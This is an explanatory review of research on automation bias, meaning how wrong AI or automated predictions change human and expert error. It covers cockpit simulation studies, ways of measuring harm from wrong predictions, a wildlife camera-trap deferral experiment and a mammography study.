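# Automation bias in AI-assisted decisions: how wrong model predictions change expert error

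## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, discounting evidence against it. The output can be a cockpit warning, a risk score, a mark on a mammogram or a chatbot's suggested diagnosis. Many organisations give a person a model's prediction but leave the final decision to that person, partly in the hope that they will catch the model's mistakes. There is less reason for that hope if experts make more errors when they see a wrong prediction than when they see no prediction.

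People make a commission error when they act on a wrong output, for example when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. They make an omission error when they miss something because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour that the software left unmarked. People can avoid commission errors by doubting what the system shows them, but to avoid omission errors they have to keep looking without a prompt.

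In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research and says medicine adopted it later. The review also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount under either label. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to rely too much on advice, whatever its source.

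### The cockpit studies of the 1990s

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues did the early work with NASA's Ames Research Center. Airlines were moving to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace dials and software monitors the aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated scenarios designed to allow both kinds of error. Holding pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment held them accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to err. However, this was a post hoc finding, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

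Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known result, in which pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down based on the message alone. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

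Missed events are harder to interpret, because people also miss things without automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that dealt with this by giving half the participants no aid. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The trials contained 100 events. For the other half of the students, an automated monitoring aid announced the events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always right.

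Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, on average, than the unaided students.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
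|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid gave a false directive | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Skitka does not report the unaided figure for the false-directive events. Subtracting the other rows from the total gives 6.01, presumably because of rounding. The report's discussion also mistakenly puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. The means give 59% and agree with the published version of the study, for which Aviation Today reports error rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without.

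Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain the result. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time in announcing events and 82% in its directives, when the actual figure was 94% for both. The students who erred most tended to think that the aid made them more accurate or that it took over responsibility for monitoring. In a follow-up with 144 participants, Skitka found that students missed an average of 1.85 out of six events, whether they flew alone or in pairs.

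The participants were students doing a simple task, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often professionals err. Unlike many later experiments, this one shows how participants performed on the same events without an aid.

### How strong the evidence is in 2026

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that people show automation bias "in some contexts". They cite older work on aviation and monitoring for both kinds of error, and they find evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, and the report gives no overall figure. Evidence from tasks done with generative AI has also accumulated since the previous edition of January 2025, they report.

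In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes to AI. The effort result suggests that the bias depends partly on how much effort checking takes, which a designer can change, and not only on what people believe about AI.

Sánchez is more cautious about medicine. The evidence that reliance on AI impairs clinicians comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Sánchez adds that investigators usually choose sample sizes to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm, so limited evidence of harm does little to show that relying on AI is safe. There is good evidence that wrong outputs can mislead people, but it is much less certain how much they do so in ordinary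 professional work, partly because studies measure different quantities.

### Three comparisons

If an article reports that wrong predictions lowered experts' accuracy by twenty points, the meaning of that figure depends on what the researchers compared the wrong-prediction cases with.

The most direct baseline is people's accuracy on the same cases when no model output is shown, called the no-prediction baseline. When the displayed prediction is wrong, the drop in accuracy from that baseline is the wrong-prediction harm, H. The rise in accuracy when the prediction is right is the right-prediction gain, G. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats uninfluenced human decisions as a necessary baseline for any study of joint decisions. Skitka's unaided group provided one, as did participants in a later experiment who sorted camera-trap photographs of wildlife without a model's prediction.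 The cases have to be the same with and without predictions because models may well go wrong on difficult cases, where people also do worse unaided.

Other investigators give everyone a prediction and compare accuracy when it is wrong with accuracy when it is right. A trial that gave physicians either intact or deliberately flawed chatbot suggestions took this form. Let b be the unaided accuracy on a set of cases. People who see right predictions on those cases score b + G, people who see wrong ones score b − H, and the difference is

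(b + G) − (b − H) = G + H.

When a trial compares experts shown right predictions with experts shown wrong ones, the gap in accuracy between the two groups combines the benefit of the right predictions with the harm of the wrong ones. If right predictions raised accuracy by fifteen points and people ignored every wrong one, the trial would still find a fifteen-point drop, even though the wrong predictions had misled nobody. Separating the benefit from the harm requires a third group that works without predictions. If the right and wrong predictions fall on different cases, the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between those cases.

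The remaining comparison follows one person through one case. The participant answers alone, sees the prediction, then answers again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* sorts the results into four outcomes:

- Over-reliance: the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person changed the answer.
- Correct self-reliance: the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person kept the answer.
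- Correct AI reliance: the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person changed the answer.
- Incorrect self-reliance: the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person kept the answer.

In most laboratory studies of automation bias, participants judge a case, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty used this design, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Asking for two answers shows when an individual changes their mind, which a comparison of two groups cannot. But someone who has already studied a case and committed to an answer is in a different position from a radiologist who opens an image with the AI's marks already on it. Omission errors that come from not looking will also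 rarely show up, because the participant has already looked. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, so this literature is a better source of measures than of facts about experts.

Some common measures do not fit neatly into any of these comparisons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several, including "advice acceptance" and "weight of advice", which measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the advice. A plain acceptance rate also counts people who would have given the same answer without the advice, so it can be high even when the model has influenced nobody.

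### When a display helps on balance

The aided students in the cockpit experiment did worse on twelve events and better overall. A short calculation shows when that happens. Let a be the share of cases that the model gets right, and let people's unaided accuracy be R on those cases and W on the cases that the model gets wrong. Without the display, overall accuracy is

aR + (1 − a)W.

With it, accuracy becomes

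a(R + G) + (1 − a)(W − H).

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the net effect of the display:

aG − (1 − a)H.

The display breaks even when aG = (1 − a)H, so the break-even model accuracy is H/(G + H). The display raises overall accuracy if the model is right more often than this and lowers it if the model is right less often.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that right predictions raise people's accuracy from 75% to 85%, so G is 10 points, and wrong predictions lower it from 60% to 45%, so H is 15 points. The break-even model accuracy is then 15/25, or 60%. If the model is right on 90% of cases, people's overall accuracy rises from 73.5% to 81%. In 1,000 cases, errors fall from 225 to 135 among the 900 with right predictions and rise from 40 to 55 among the 100 with wrong ones. The display therefore prevents 90 errors and causes 15. A hospital that looked only at its total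 would see the improvement but miss the increased risk to patients whose cases had wrong predictions.

Skitka's means provide real data for the same calculation. On the 88 of 100 events where the aid was right, it raised accuracy from about 82% to 94%, a G of 12.7 points. On the 12 where it was wrong, it lowered accuracy from about 99% to 47%, an H of 51.6 points. The net effect is 0.88 × 12.7 − 0.12 × 51.6, or 5 points, which matches the difference in overall accuracy. The aid would break even if it were right about 80% of the time. It improved accuracy overall, even though H was four times G, because it was seldom wrong.

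The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in medicine. It also holds G and H fixed while a varies, though people might well trust an aid less if it failed one time in five. Still, it shows why total accuracy in an experiment is a poor guide to total accuracy in practice. Researchers studying errors need many of them, so they may make the model wrong far more often than a deployed system would be. With the invented figures and a model that is wrong half the time, the display lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points, even though people respond to each prediction as before.

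### The switch rate

H and G both result from people switching to the model's answer, which only those who first disagreed with it can do. Let d be the share of answers in a set of cases on which people, working alone, disagree with the model. Let s be the switch rate, the share of those disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer after seeing it. Before people see the model's answers, a share 1 − d of their own answers match. Afterwards the share is (1 − d) + ds, assuming that people who already agreed keep their answers. The shift towards the model is therefore d × s.

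Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. When the two agree, it is impossible to tell which one the person followed.

When a question has only two possible answers, the arithmetic becomes very simple. On wrong-prediction cases, the people who disagree with the model are the people who are right, so H equals unaided accuracy times the switch rate. In the invented example, 60% are right alone and a quarter of them switch, which gives the 15 points. On right-prediction cases, 25% disagree and 40% of those switch, which gives the 10. (With more than two answers, the shift towards the model is still d × s, but accuracy falls only by the share of switchers who had been right.)

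A larger H therefore need not mean more deference. Suppose two groups both switch to the model's answer in a quarter of disagreements. If one group is right 60% of the time unaided on the wrong-prediction cases, its accuracy on them falls by 15 points. If the other is right 90% of the time, its accuracy falls by 22.5 points. The second group looks more biased, though both defer to the model equally often. H can also be small simply because people tend to make the same mistakes as the model on their own.

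In the invented example, the same behaviour gives three quite different results depending on how it is measured. Compared with the no-prediction baseline, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 15 points. A before-and-after design would show that people abandoned a correct answer 25% of the time. Comparing right-prediction with wrong-prediction cases would show a 40-point gap in accuracy (85% versus 45%), made up of 15 points of harm from wrong predictions, 10 points of missing benefit from right ones and 15 points from the difference in difficulty between the cases.

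### Reasonable reliance and bias

An H above zero means that wrong predictions cause errors, but it isn't enough to establish bias. Someone who follows a source that is usually right will be wrong whenever the source is, yet following it may still be their best option.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system in one of the rare cases it gets wrong. Relying on the system was inappropriate judged by the outcome, but clearly sound as a strategy. Fok and Weld call these outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, and prefer the latter. They point out that outcome grading can produce opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, the AI recommends both, and one later defaults. A lender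 who followed both recommendations would be judged right to rely on the system once and wrong once, despite having no way to tell the files apart.

The invented example shows how far the two standards can diverge. The model is right on 90% of cases. People disagree with it in 285 cases out of 1,000, and it is right in 225 of those. Someone with no other information should yield every time, to score 90%. The people in the example yield in about 37% of disagreements and score 81%, so they follow the model too little, even though a wrong prediction lowers their accuracy by 15 points. If the model were right on half of all cases, it would be right in only 29% of the disagreements, and people with no other information should never yield.

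Guo and colleagues base their definition of over-reliance on this reasoning. They calculate how often an ideal decision-maker, who draws the correct inference from all the available information, would follow the AI when the person and the AI disagree. People over-rely if they follow it more often than that and under-rely if they follow it less. This definition resolves a contradiction in earlier research. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

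Guo and colleagues then divide the lost performance into two parts. One comes from switching too often or too seldom, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from switching on the wrong cases. Discrimination loss can be very large. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, and 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

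Expertise should help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In an example from Fok and Weld, an experienced photographer usually lets the camera set the exposure but overrides it in snow, where automatic exposure is known to fail. An expert who follows a wrong prediction shows automation bias only if there was a sign of the error and the expert discounted it. The cockpit experiment comes close to isolating this bias because the students knew that their gauges were always right. However accurate the aid was, its accuracy could not justify following a directive that the gauges contradicted. The aided students also tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others, so any attention they saved by not checking the gauges did not improve their tracking.

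Clinicians seldom have an infallible source to check a model against. To judge whether they followed a model too readily, one has to know how often it was right, what the case showed, and what the investigators said about the model beforehand. If investigators describe a model as highly accurate but make every third prediction wrong, participants who follow it may be acting sensibly on what they know, and H will measure the effect of the misleading description along with any bias.

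## Wildlife photographs: showing the prediction, the deferral notice, both or neither

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Each photograph came with an AI model's prediction, a message that the model had left the decision to the participant, both, or neither. The experiment has a no-prediction baseline and separates the effect of seeing a prediction from the effect of knowing that the model was unreliable on that photograph.

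The participants came from Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in research for pay. Their results show how lay people respond to a model's errors and do not measure expert error.

### Which photographs the system hands over

A camera trap takes a picture when it detects movement nearby. In the Snapshot Serengeti project, volunteers label such pictures online, and the project combines several volunteers' answers into a consensus label. About seven in ten pictures contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. Removing the empty pictures early saves a lot of work, but they can be hard to identify because an animal may be camouflaged, partly out of the frame or far away.

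Bondi and colleagues used a group of models that together give each image x a score m(x) between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the models are confident there is an animal, and a score near 0 that they are confident there is none. The system uses selective prediction, which means that it decides some cases itself and leaves the others to a person. It defers to the person when the score falls within an interval:

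θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂.

Outside the interval, the model's answer stands.

To choose the two limits, the researchers took images for which they had the model's score, the consensus label and individual volunteers' answers. For any pair of limits, they could calculate how accurate the combined system would have been if it used the volunteer's answer inside the interval and the model's answer outside it. They then looked for the pair that gave the highest accuracy while deferring on no more than a set share of images. A computer can find it by trying every pair on a grid (5,151 pairs in steps of 0.01). The accuracy measure gave equal weight to images with animals and empty images, regardless of how many there were of each.

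The cap on deferrals reflects the human time available. Bondi and colleagues chose to defer about 1% of images. They estimated that a person would need at most about 3 hours to review a month's deferred images, compared with 302 hours to review all 109,000.

On the data used to choose the limits, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 99.4%, so they were seldom both wrong. On a separate test set of about 150,000 images, the rule deferred on 1,297. The model was right on only 57.7% of those images, compared with 97.8% of the rest, so the rule did pick out images on which the model was unreliable.

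However, the volunteers who supplied the labels saw no messages from a model. If people answer differently once they know what the model predicted, or that it deferred, the combined system will not perform as calculated. Bondi and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether people's answers change in this way.

### The four conditions

Participants first read an introduction to camera-trap images and to the model, including the fact that it could defer. They practised on ten images with the model's help, and the model was right on nine of them. They then labelled 80 images, 20 under each of four conditions:

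- Neither message: the participant saw only the image.
- Deferral notice alone: a message said that the model had deferred.
- Prediction alone: a message gave the model's prediction, such as "no animal present".
- Both messages: the participant read that the model had deferred and also what it predicted.

Participants answered on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present", which recorded their confidence as well as their answer.

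The researchers drew all 80 images from those on which the rule had deferred, but did not tell participants this. According to the lead author's slides (Bondi-Kelly, in *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*), the set contained 20 images with animals that the model found, 20 with animals that it missed, 20 empty images that it recognised as empty and 20 empty images in which it predicted an animal. The model was therefore wrong on half of them. The researchers randomly assigned the images to conditions four times and gave each assignment to about 50 participants.

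### Accuracy under each condition

Participants were right on 58.4% of images with neither message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone. Guessing would have scored 50%. Bondi and colleagues also report that accuracy averaged 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it, and 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from those averages.

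| | No prediction | Prediction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% | 60.4% |
| Average | 60.2% | 57.8% | |

On average, the notice raised accuracy by 3 points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. The overall effect of one message did not detectably depend on whether the other was shown (p = 0.38).

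The averages combine very different results for right and wrong predictions. When the model was wrong, participants who saw the prediction alone were right only 41.9% of the time. That is worse than guessing and 8.7 points below their accuracy with neither message. This drop is H, the wrong-prediction harm. When the model was right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points, which is G, the right-prediction gain.

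In the other three conditions, including the one with both messages, accuracy on the wrong-prediction images stayed close to 50%, so a wrong prediction apparently did little harm when participants also knew that the model had deferred. Overall accuracy was still about three points lower with both messages than with the notice alone. That loss seems to have come from the images with correct predictions, where accuracy, calculated by subtraction, was roughly 73% with the notice alone and 67% with both messages.

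This is odd, because someone who ignores a correct prediction should do no worse than someone who never saw it. Participants may have reacted against predictions from a model that had deferred, or the images in that condition may have been harder. The analysis of variance does suggest that the notice changed how people used the predictions. By far the strongest effect involving the messages was the interaction of the notice, the prediction and whether the model was right (F = 54.8, compared with 18.9 for the notice alone).

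### How far people moved towards the model

To measure the model's influence more directly, Bondi and colleagues calculated a conformity score for each image. The score is the share of participants who agreed with the model when they saw only its prediction, minus the share who agreed with it when they saw neither message. The average was 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues describe this as influence on 8% of trials, but it is a net figure, so the true share is higher if the prediction also moved some people away from the model's answer.

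The score was 0.116 when participants had low confidence and 0.045 when they had high confidence. Bondi and colleagues expected this difference because, in psychological studies of joint decisions, people give another person's judgment more weight when they are less sure of their own.

They also write that participants "integrated" incorrect predictions more than correct ones, since the loss of 8.7 points was larger than the gain of 5.1. The published figures do not support the implication that wrong predictions were more persuasive.

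When shown neither message, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of answers where it was right and 44.9% where it was wrong. The switch rate is the change in accuracy divided by the share of answers on which they disagreed with the model (30.4% and 55.1%, respectively). Bondi and colleagues also report that participants who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of images the model got right and 50.5% of images it got wrong, which gives a second estimate. The switch rates in this table are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

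| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model | 5.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Disagreed beforehand, from agreement figures | 30.4% | 55.1% |
| Switch rate | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Disagreed beforehand, from accuracy figures | 33.7% | 50.5% |
| Switch rate | 15.1% | 17.2% |

On either estimate, participants gave way in about 15 to 17% of disagreements, whether the model was right or wrong. Right predictions were slightly more persuasive on the first estimate and wrong ones on the second, so there is no sign of a real difference. These are again net rates, because different people saw each image with and without the prediction. Wrong predictions did more damage because there were more people they could mislead.

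Bondi and colleagues themselves explain that most people already agree with the model when it is right, so it can help only a few, whereas fewer agree when it is wrong, so it can mislead more. Their phrase about integration is therefore best read as describing the totals, not how readily anyone was persuaded.

Some of the difference between low and high confidence may have the same cause. People who are unsure split more evenly between the two answers, so more of them are likely to disagree with the model. If participants disagreed with it on 50% of low-confidence answers and 25% of high-confidence ones, conformity scores of 0.116 and 0.045 would correspond to switch rates of 23% and 18%, a much smaller relative difference. Bondi and colleagues do not report disagreement by confidence, so it is unclear how much of the link between confidence and conformity would remain after adjusting for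 it.

Participants switched to the model's prediction as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which also means that they had no useful sense of when to trust it.

### When the prediction would have helped

With these results the break-even model accuracy, H/(G + H), is 8.7/13.8, or about 63%.

In the experiment the model was right half the time, by design, so the prediction cost participants about 1.8 points. That exaggerates the cost in use. On all 1,297 deferred images the model was right 57.7% of the time, and the net effect would be

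0.577 × 5.1 − 0.423 × 8.7 = −0.7 points.

This comes to about ten extra errors in 1,297 images, a small loss that is sensitive to the estimates. If G were 6.4 points instead of 5.1, showing the prediction would not change the total number of errors on these images.

The equal switch rates make the break-even point easier to understand. Let d_R and d_W be the shares of people who disagree with the model beforehand on images that it gets right and wrong. If everyone switches at the same rate s, then G = s × d_R and H = s × d_W, and the break-even accuracy becomes

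H/(G + H) = d_W/(d_R + d_W).

The switch rate cancels out, so the break-even point is the same however often people defer, although those who defer more gain or lose more on either side of it. The prediction helps if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements. Based on the agreement figures, the model would be right in about 43% of disagreements on the full set of deferred images.

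This problem probably affects selective prediction in general, because a rule that defers when the model is unreliable gives people the cases where its predictions are least useful to see. The model is 97.8% accurate on the other images, far above any plausible break-even point, but nobody reviews those images.

The model was right nine times out of ten in the practice round, which made it look more accurate than it was on the images that followed. If it had stayed that accurate and participants had disagreed with it just as often, it would have been right in about 83% of disagreements, and following it in only one disagreement out of six would have been far too seldom. On the images they actually received, participants with no other information should never have followed the model when they disagreed with it. The 8.7-point harm therefore combines any bias they had with the effect of an unrepresentative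 practice round.

The stakes are low in this application because the rule deferred on less than 1% of images. Raising human accuracy on those images by 3.5 points would raise the accuracy of the whole system by about 0.03 points. More importantly for the estimate behind the rule, participants who saw no prediction would have been right about 59.6% of the time on the natural mix of deferred images, barely two points more than the model, so deferring to these participants would have improved accuracy very little.

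### Reasons for caution

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti images. The notice improved both experts' accuracy, but the other effects followed a somewhat different pattern. With 20 images in each condition, one answer changes an expert's score by five percentage points, so these two experts' results are almost no evidence about experts in general. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions from clinicians reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives.

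The experiment does not show why the notice helped. Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the images were difficult and concentrated harder, and they suggest that later researchers record response times. But each participant saw images with and without the notice. If they took extra care over the images with a notice, they may have taken less care over the rest, in which case some of the three-point difference would come from worse performance on those images. In a deployed system, people would see only deferred images, so this contrast would not exist.

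Mixing the conditions makes the effect of the predictions similarly hard to interpret. Participants knew that the model sometimes deferred, and they saw a deferral notice on half of the images. When they saw a prediction without a notice, they could reasonably conclude that the model had not deferred on that image, although it had deferred on all of them. The 8.7-point harm may therefore be partly due to a false impression that the model was confident, and it could be smaller for people who had never heard of deferral.

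The results also have a statistical problem, which affects the notice more than the prediction. The agreement figures imply that accuracy with neither message was 69.6% on images the model got right and 55.1% on images it got wrong, for an average of 62.4%. The main analysis, which averages over participants, gives 58.4% for the same condition. The two averages should be almost equal if every image appeared equally often in every condition. The gap of four points suggests that the random allocations gave some conditions harder images than others, and it is larger than the 3.5 points by which the notice alone improved accuracy. The significance tests for the two messages treat the participants as a sample but not the images, so they do not rule out image difficulty as an explanation for the effects. The conformity score is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares each image with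 itself.

A few of the model's apparent errors may be correct predictions counted as wrong because the image was mislabelled. The cameras often took pictures in threes, and volunteers labelled the three together, so an image could be labelled as showing an animal that had already walked out of view. Bondi and colleagues found three such images in a random sample of 400 training images. Deferred images are also rare, though, and faulty labels could be more common among them.

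### Later experiments on deferral

No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes only "a handful" of studies on how deferral affects the people who receive the cases, and none of those it discusses repeats the four conditions.

Pesenti and colleagues showed participants no predictions in their own experiment, but it bears on the assumption that Bondi and colleagues set out to test. They asked 226 people on Prolific to classify 150 images of galaxies, all of which a model had deferred on, as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images showed smooth ones, 62% when nine in ten did, and 79% when one in ten did. The images came from the same pools each time. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants distrusted long runs of the same answer, as students do in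 multiple-choice exams, although they call the evidence for this inconclusive. So even without any message, people's accuracy on a deferred case can depend on which other cases the system sends them. This probably had little effect on the Serengeti rule, since its deferred images were fairly balanced, with 603 containing animals and 694 empty.

There is little research on the notice itself. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, reports that in a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues, delegating tasks to people improved their performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about the delegation. The benefit seems to have come from the choice of tasks, not from telling people about the delegation. This does not contradict the Serengeti result, since a notice could still add a benefit, but it provides no independent evidence that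 it does.

Predictions on deferred cases have not done harm in every study. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes a pilot study in which a language model offered guidance on the cases it deferred. Every participant became more accurate with the guidance. Participants also changed their answers at different rates depending on whether the model was right, and when they disagreed with a wrong model, the guidance still helped them reach the correct answer. The Serengeti participants did not distinguish between right and wrong predictions in this way, possibly because they saw only the prediction and had nothing to check, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

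*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a result between these two. In an online fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases together with its prediction. However, showing the prediction added a negligible amount to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. People gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. This drop in effort makes it more plausible that a deferral notice could increase effort, though it does not test such a notice. By the Serengeti figures, the net effect of the prediction is also close to zero on a realistic mix of deferred images, so the two experiments' results differ less than their recommendations.

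A designer could decide case by case whether to show a prediction. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing information on a case as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is a person's expected error without the information and r₁ is their expected error with it. They prove that the best policy shows the information where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if there is a limit on how often it can be shown. Averaged over a group of cases, and counting all errors equally, the value is the same quantity as aG − (1 − a)H. For the deferred Serengeti images it comes to about −0.7 points, so a designer who had to treat them all alike would keep the predictions hidden.

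Estimating the value of showing information in individual cases requires data from people who worked with and without it. The historical labels behind the Serengeti rule lacked such data. In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues found that people did at least as well when the learned policy chose what to show as when they chose for themselves. The advantage varied between tasks, possibly because participants followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

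### Camera-trap labelling since the experiment

Ecologists have continued to combine people and models to label camera-trap images, but they have mostly measured speed or the accuracy of the final labels. Clarfeld, Sirén and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a tandem human-machine approach to labelling of wildlife*, had six people label images from Vermont and Maine, with and without boxes that a model had drawn around animals, people and vehicles. The boxes could save time overall, but wrong predictions could make labelling slower than it was without boxes. People who slow down at a wrong box may well be noticing the error, which would lose them time but differ from the harm that Bondi and colleagues found when predictions were wrong.

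*Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes how Snapshot Serengeti now uses a model alongside its volunteers. If two volunteers agree with the model that an image is empty, the project accepts the label. If one of them disagrees, three more people vote and the majority decides. When volunteers name species, the number of votes depends on the species, the model's confidence and how far the volunteers agree. Measured against labels from experienced wildlife researchers, the model alone had an error rate of 34.89% and the combined process 8.73%.

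The combined process did worse than the model alone on two of the 44 species classes. The error rate rose from 7.24% to 9.5% for Thomson's gazelles, and from 37.19% to 44.63% for aardwolves because many volunteers mistook them for striped hyenas. Huebner and colleagues suggest that volunteers were eager to see hyenas, an explanation that does not involve automation. They also recommend telling volunteers that they are correcting a model's labels, to prevent complacency. But they did not compare volunteers who saw the model's labels with those who did not, so their results cannot show whether the labels misled anyone.

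A project can also collect people's answers without showing anybody the model's prediction, then compare the two. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, the consensus of anonymous contributors was right 71% of the time and the AI 78%. When the two agreed, they were right 98% of the time. Agreement is strong evidence here because sources that make different mistakes seldom give the same wrong answer.

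Showing people the prediction first would weaken that evidence, since some would agree because they had seen it. The Serengeti figures give a rough estimate of this effect. When participants had not seen the prediction, the model was right in 60.8% of the cases where they agreed with it. Adding the shifts of 5.1 and 8.7 points to the agreement rates lowers this to 58.2%. The images were very difficult and agreement was weak evidence even without the prediction, but showing the prediction reduced the gain from agreement over the model's 50% accuracy by about a quarter, from 10.8 points to 8.2.

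For many surveys, human review of individual images may matter less than it did in 2022. Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports a study in which researchers used fully automatic labels for images from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. For most species, the resulting models of wildlife closely matched those based on experts' labels.

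There may be a better way to choose images for expert review than by an interval of uncertain scores. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke and Harrell, 2026) proposes sending experts the images that would most improve the ecological estimates, such as the probability that a species occurs at a site. An image can be very hard to classify but make little difference to those estimates, in which case an expert's time is better spent on another one.

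## Mammograms: wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience makes radiologists less likely to follow a model's wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves so they could choose which ones would be wrong.

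Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale that links what a radiologist sees to what should happen next:

- 1: nothing abnormal.
- 2: a benign finding.
- 3: probably benign, which usually leads to another scan some months later.
- 4: suspicious, which usually leads to a biopsy.
- 5: highly suggestive of cancer, which also leads to a biopsy.

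The suggestions on the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. This table combines the paper's results with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Experience | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when suggestion right | Correct when suggestion wrong | Gap |
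|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists still chose the correct category for about five out of 12 mammograms, while the less experienced ones did so for two or three out of 12.

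### What the gap includes

The radiologists read every mammogram with a suggestion, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The gap therefore combines H with the benefit of right suggestions and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, H would be about 30 points, or half of the gap.

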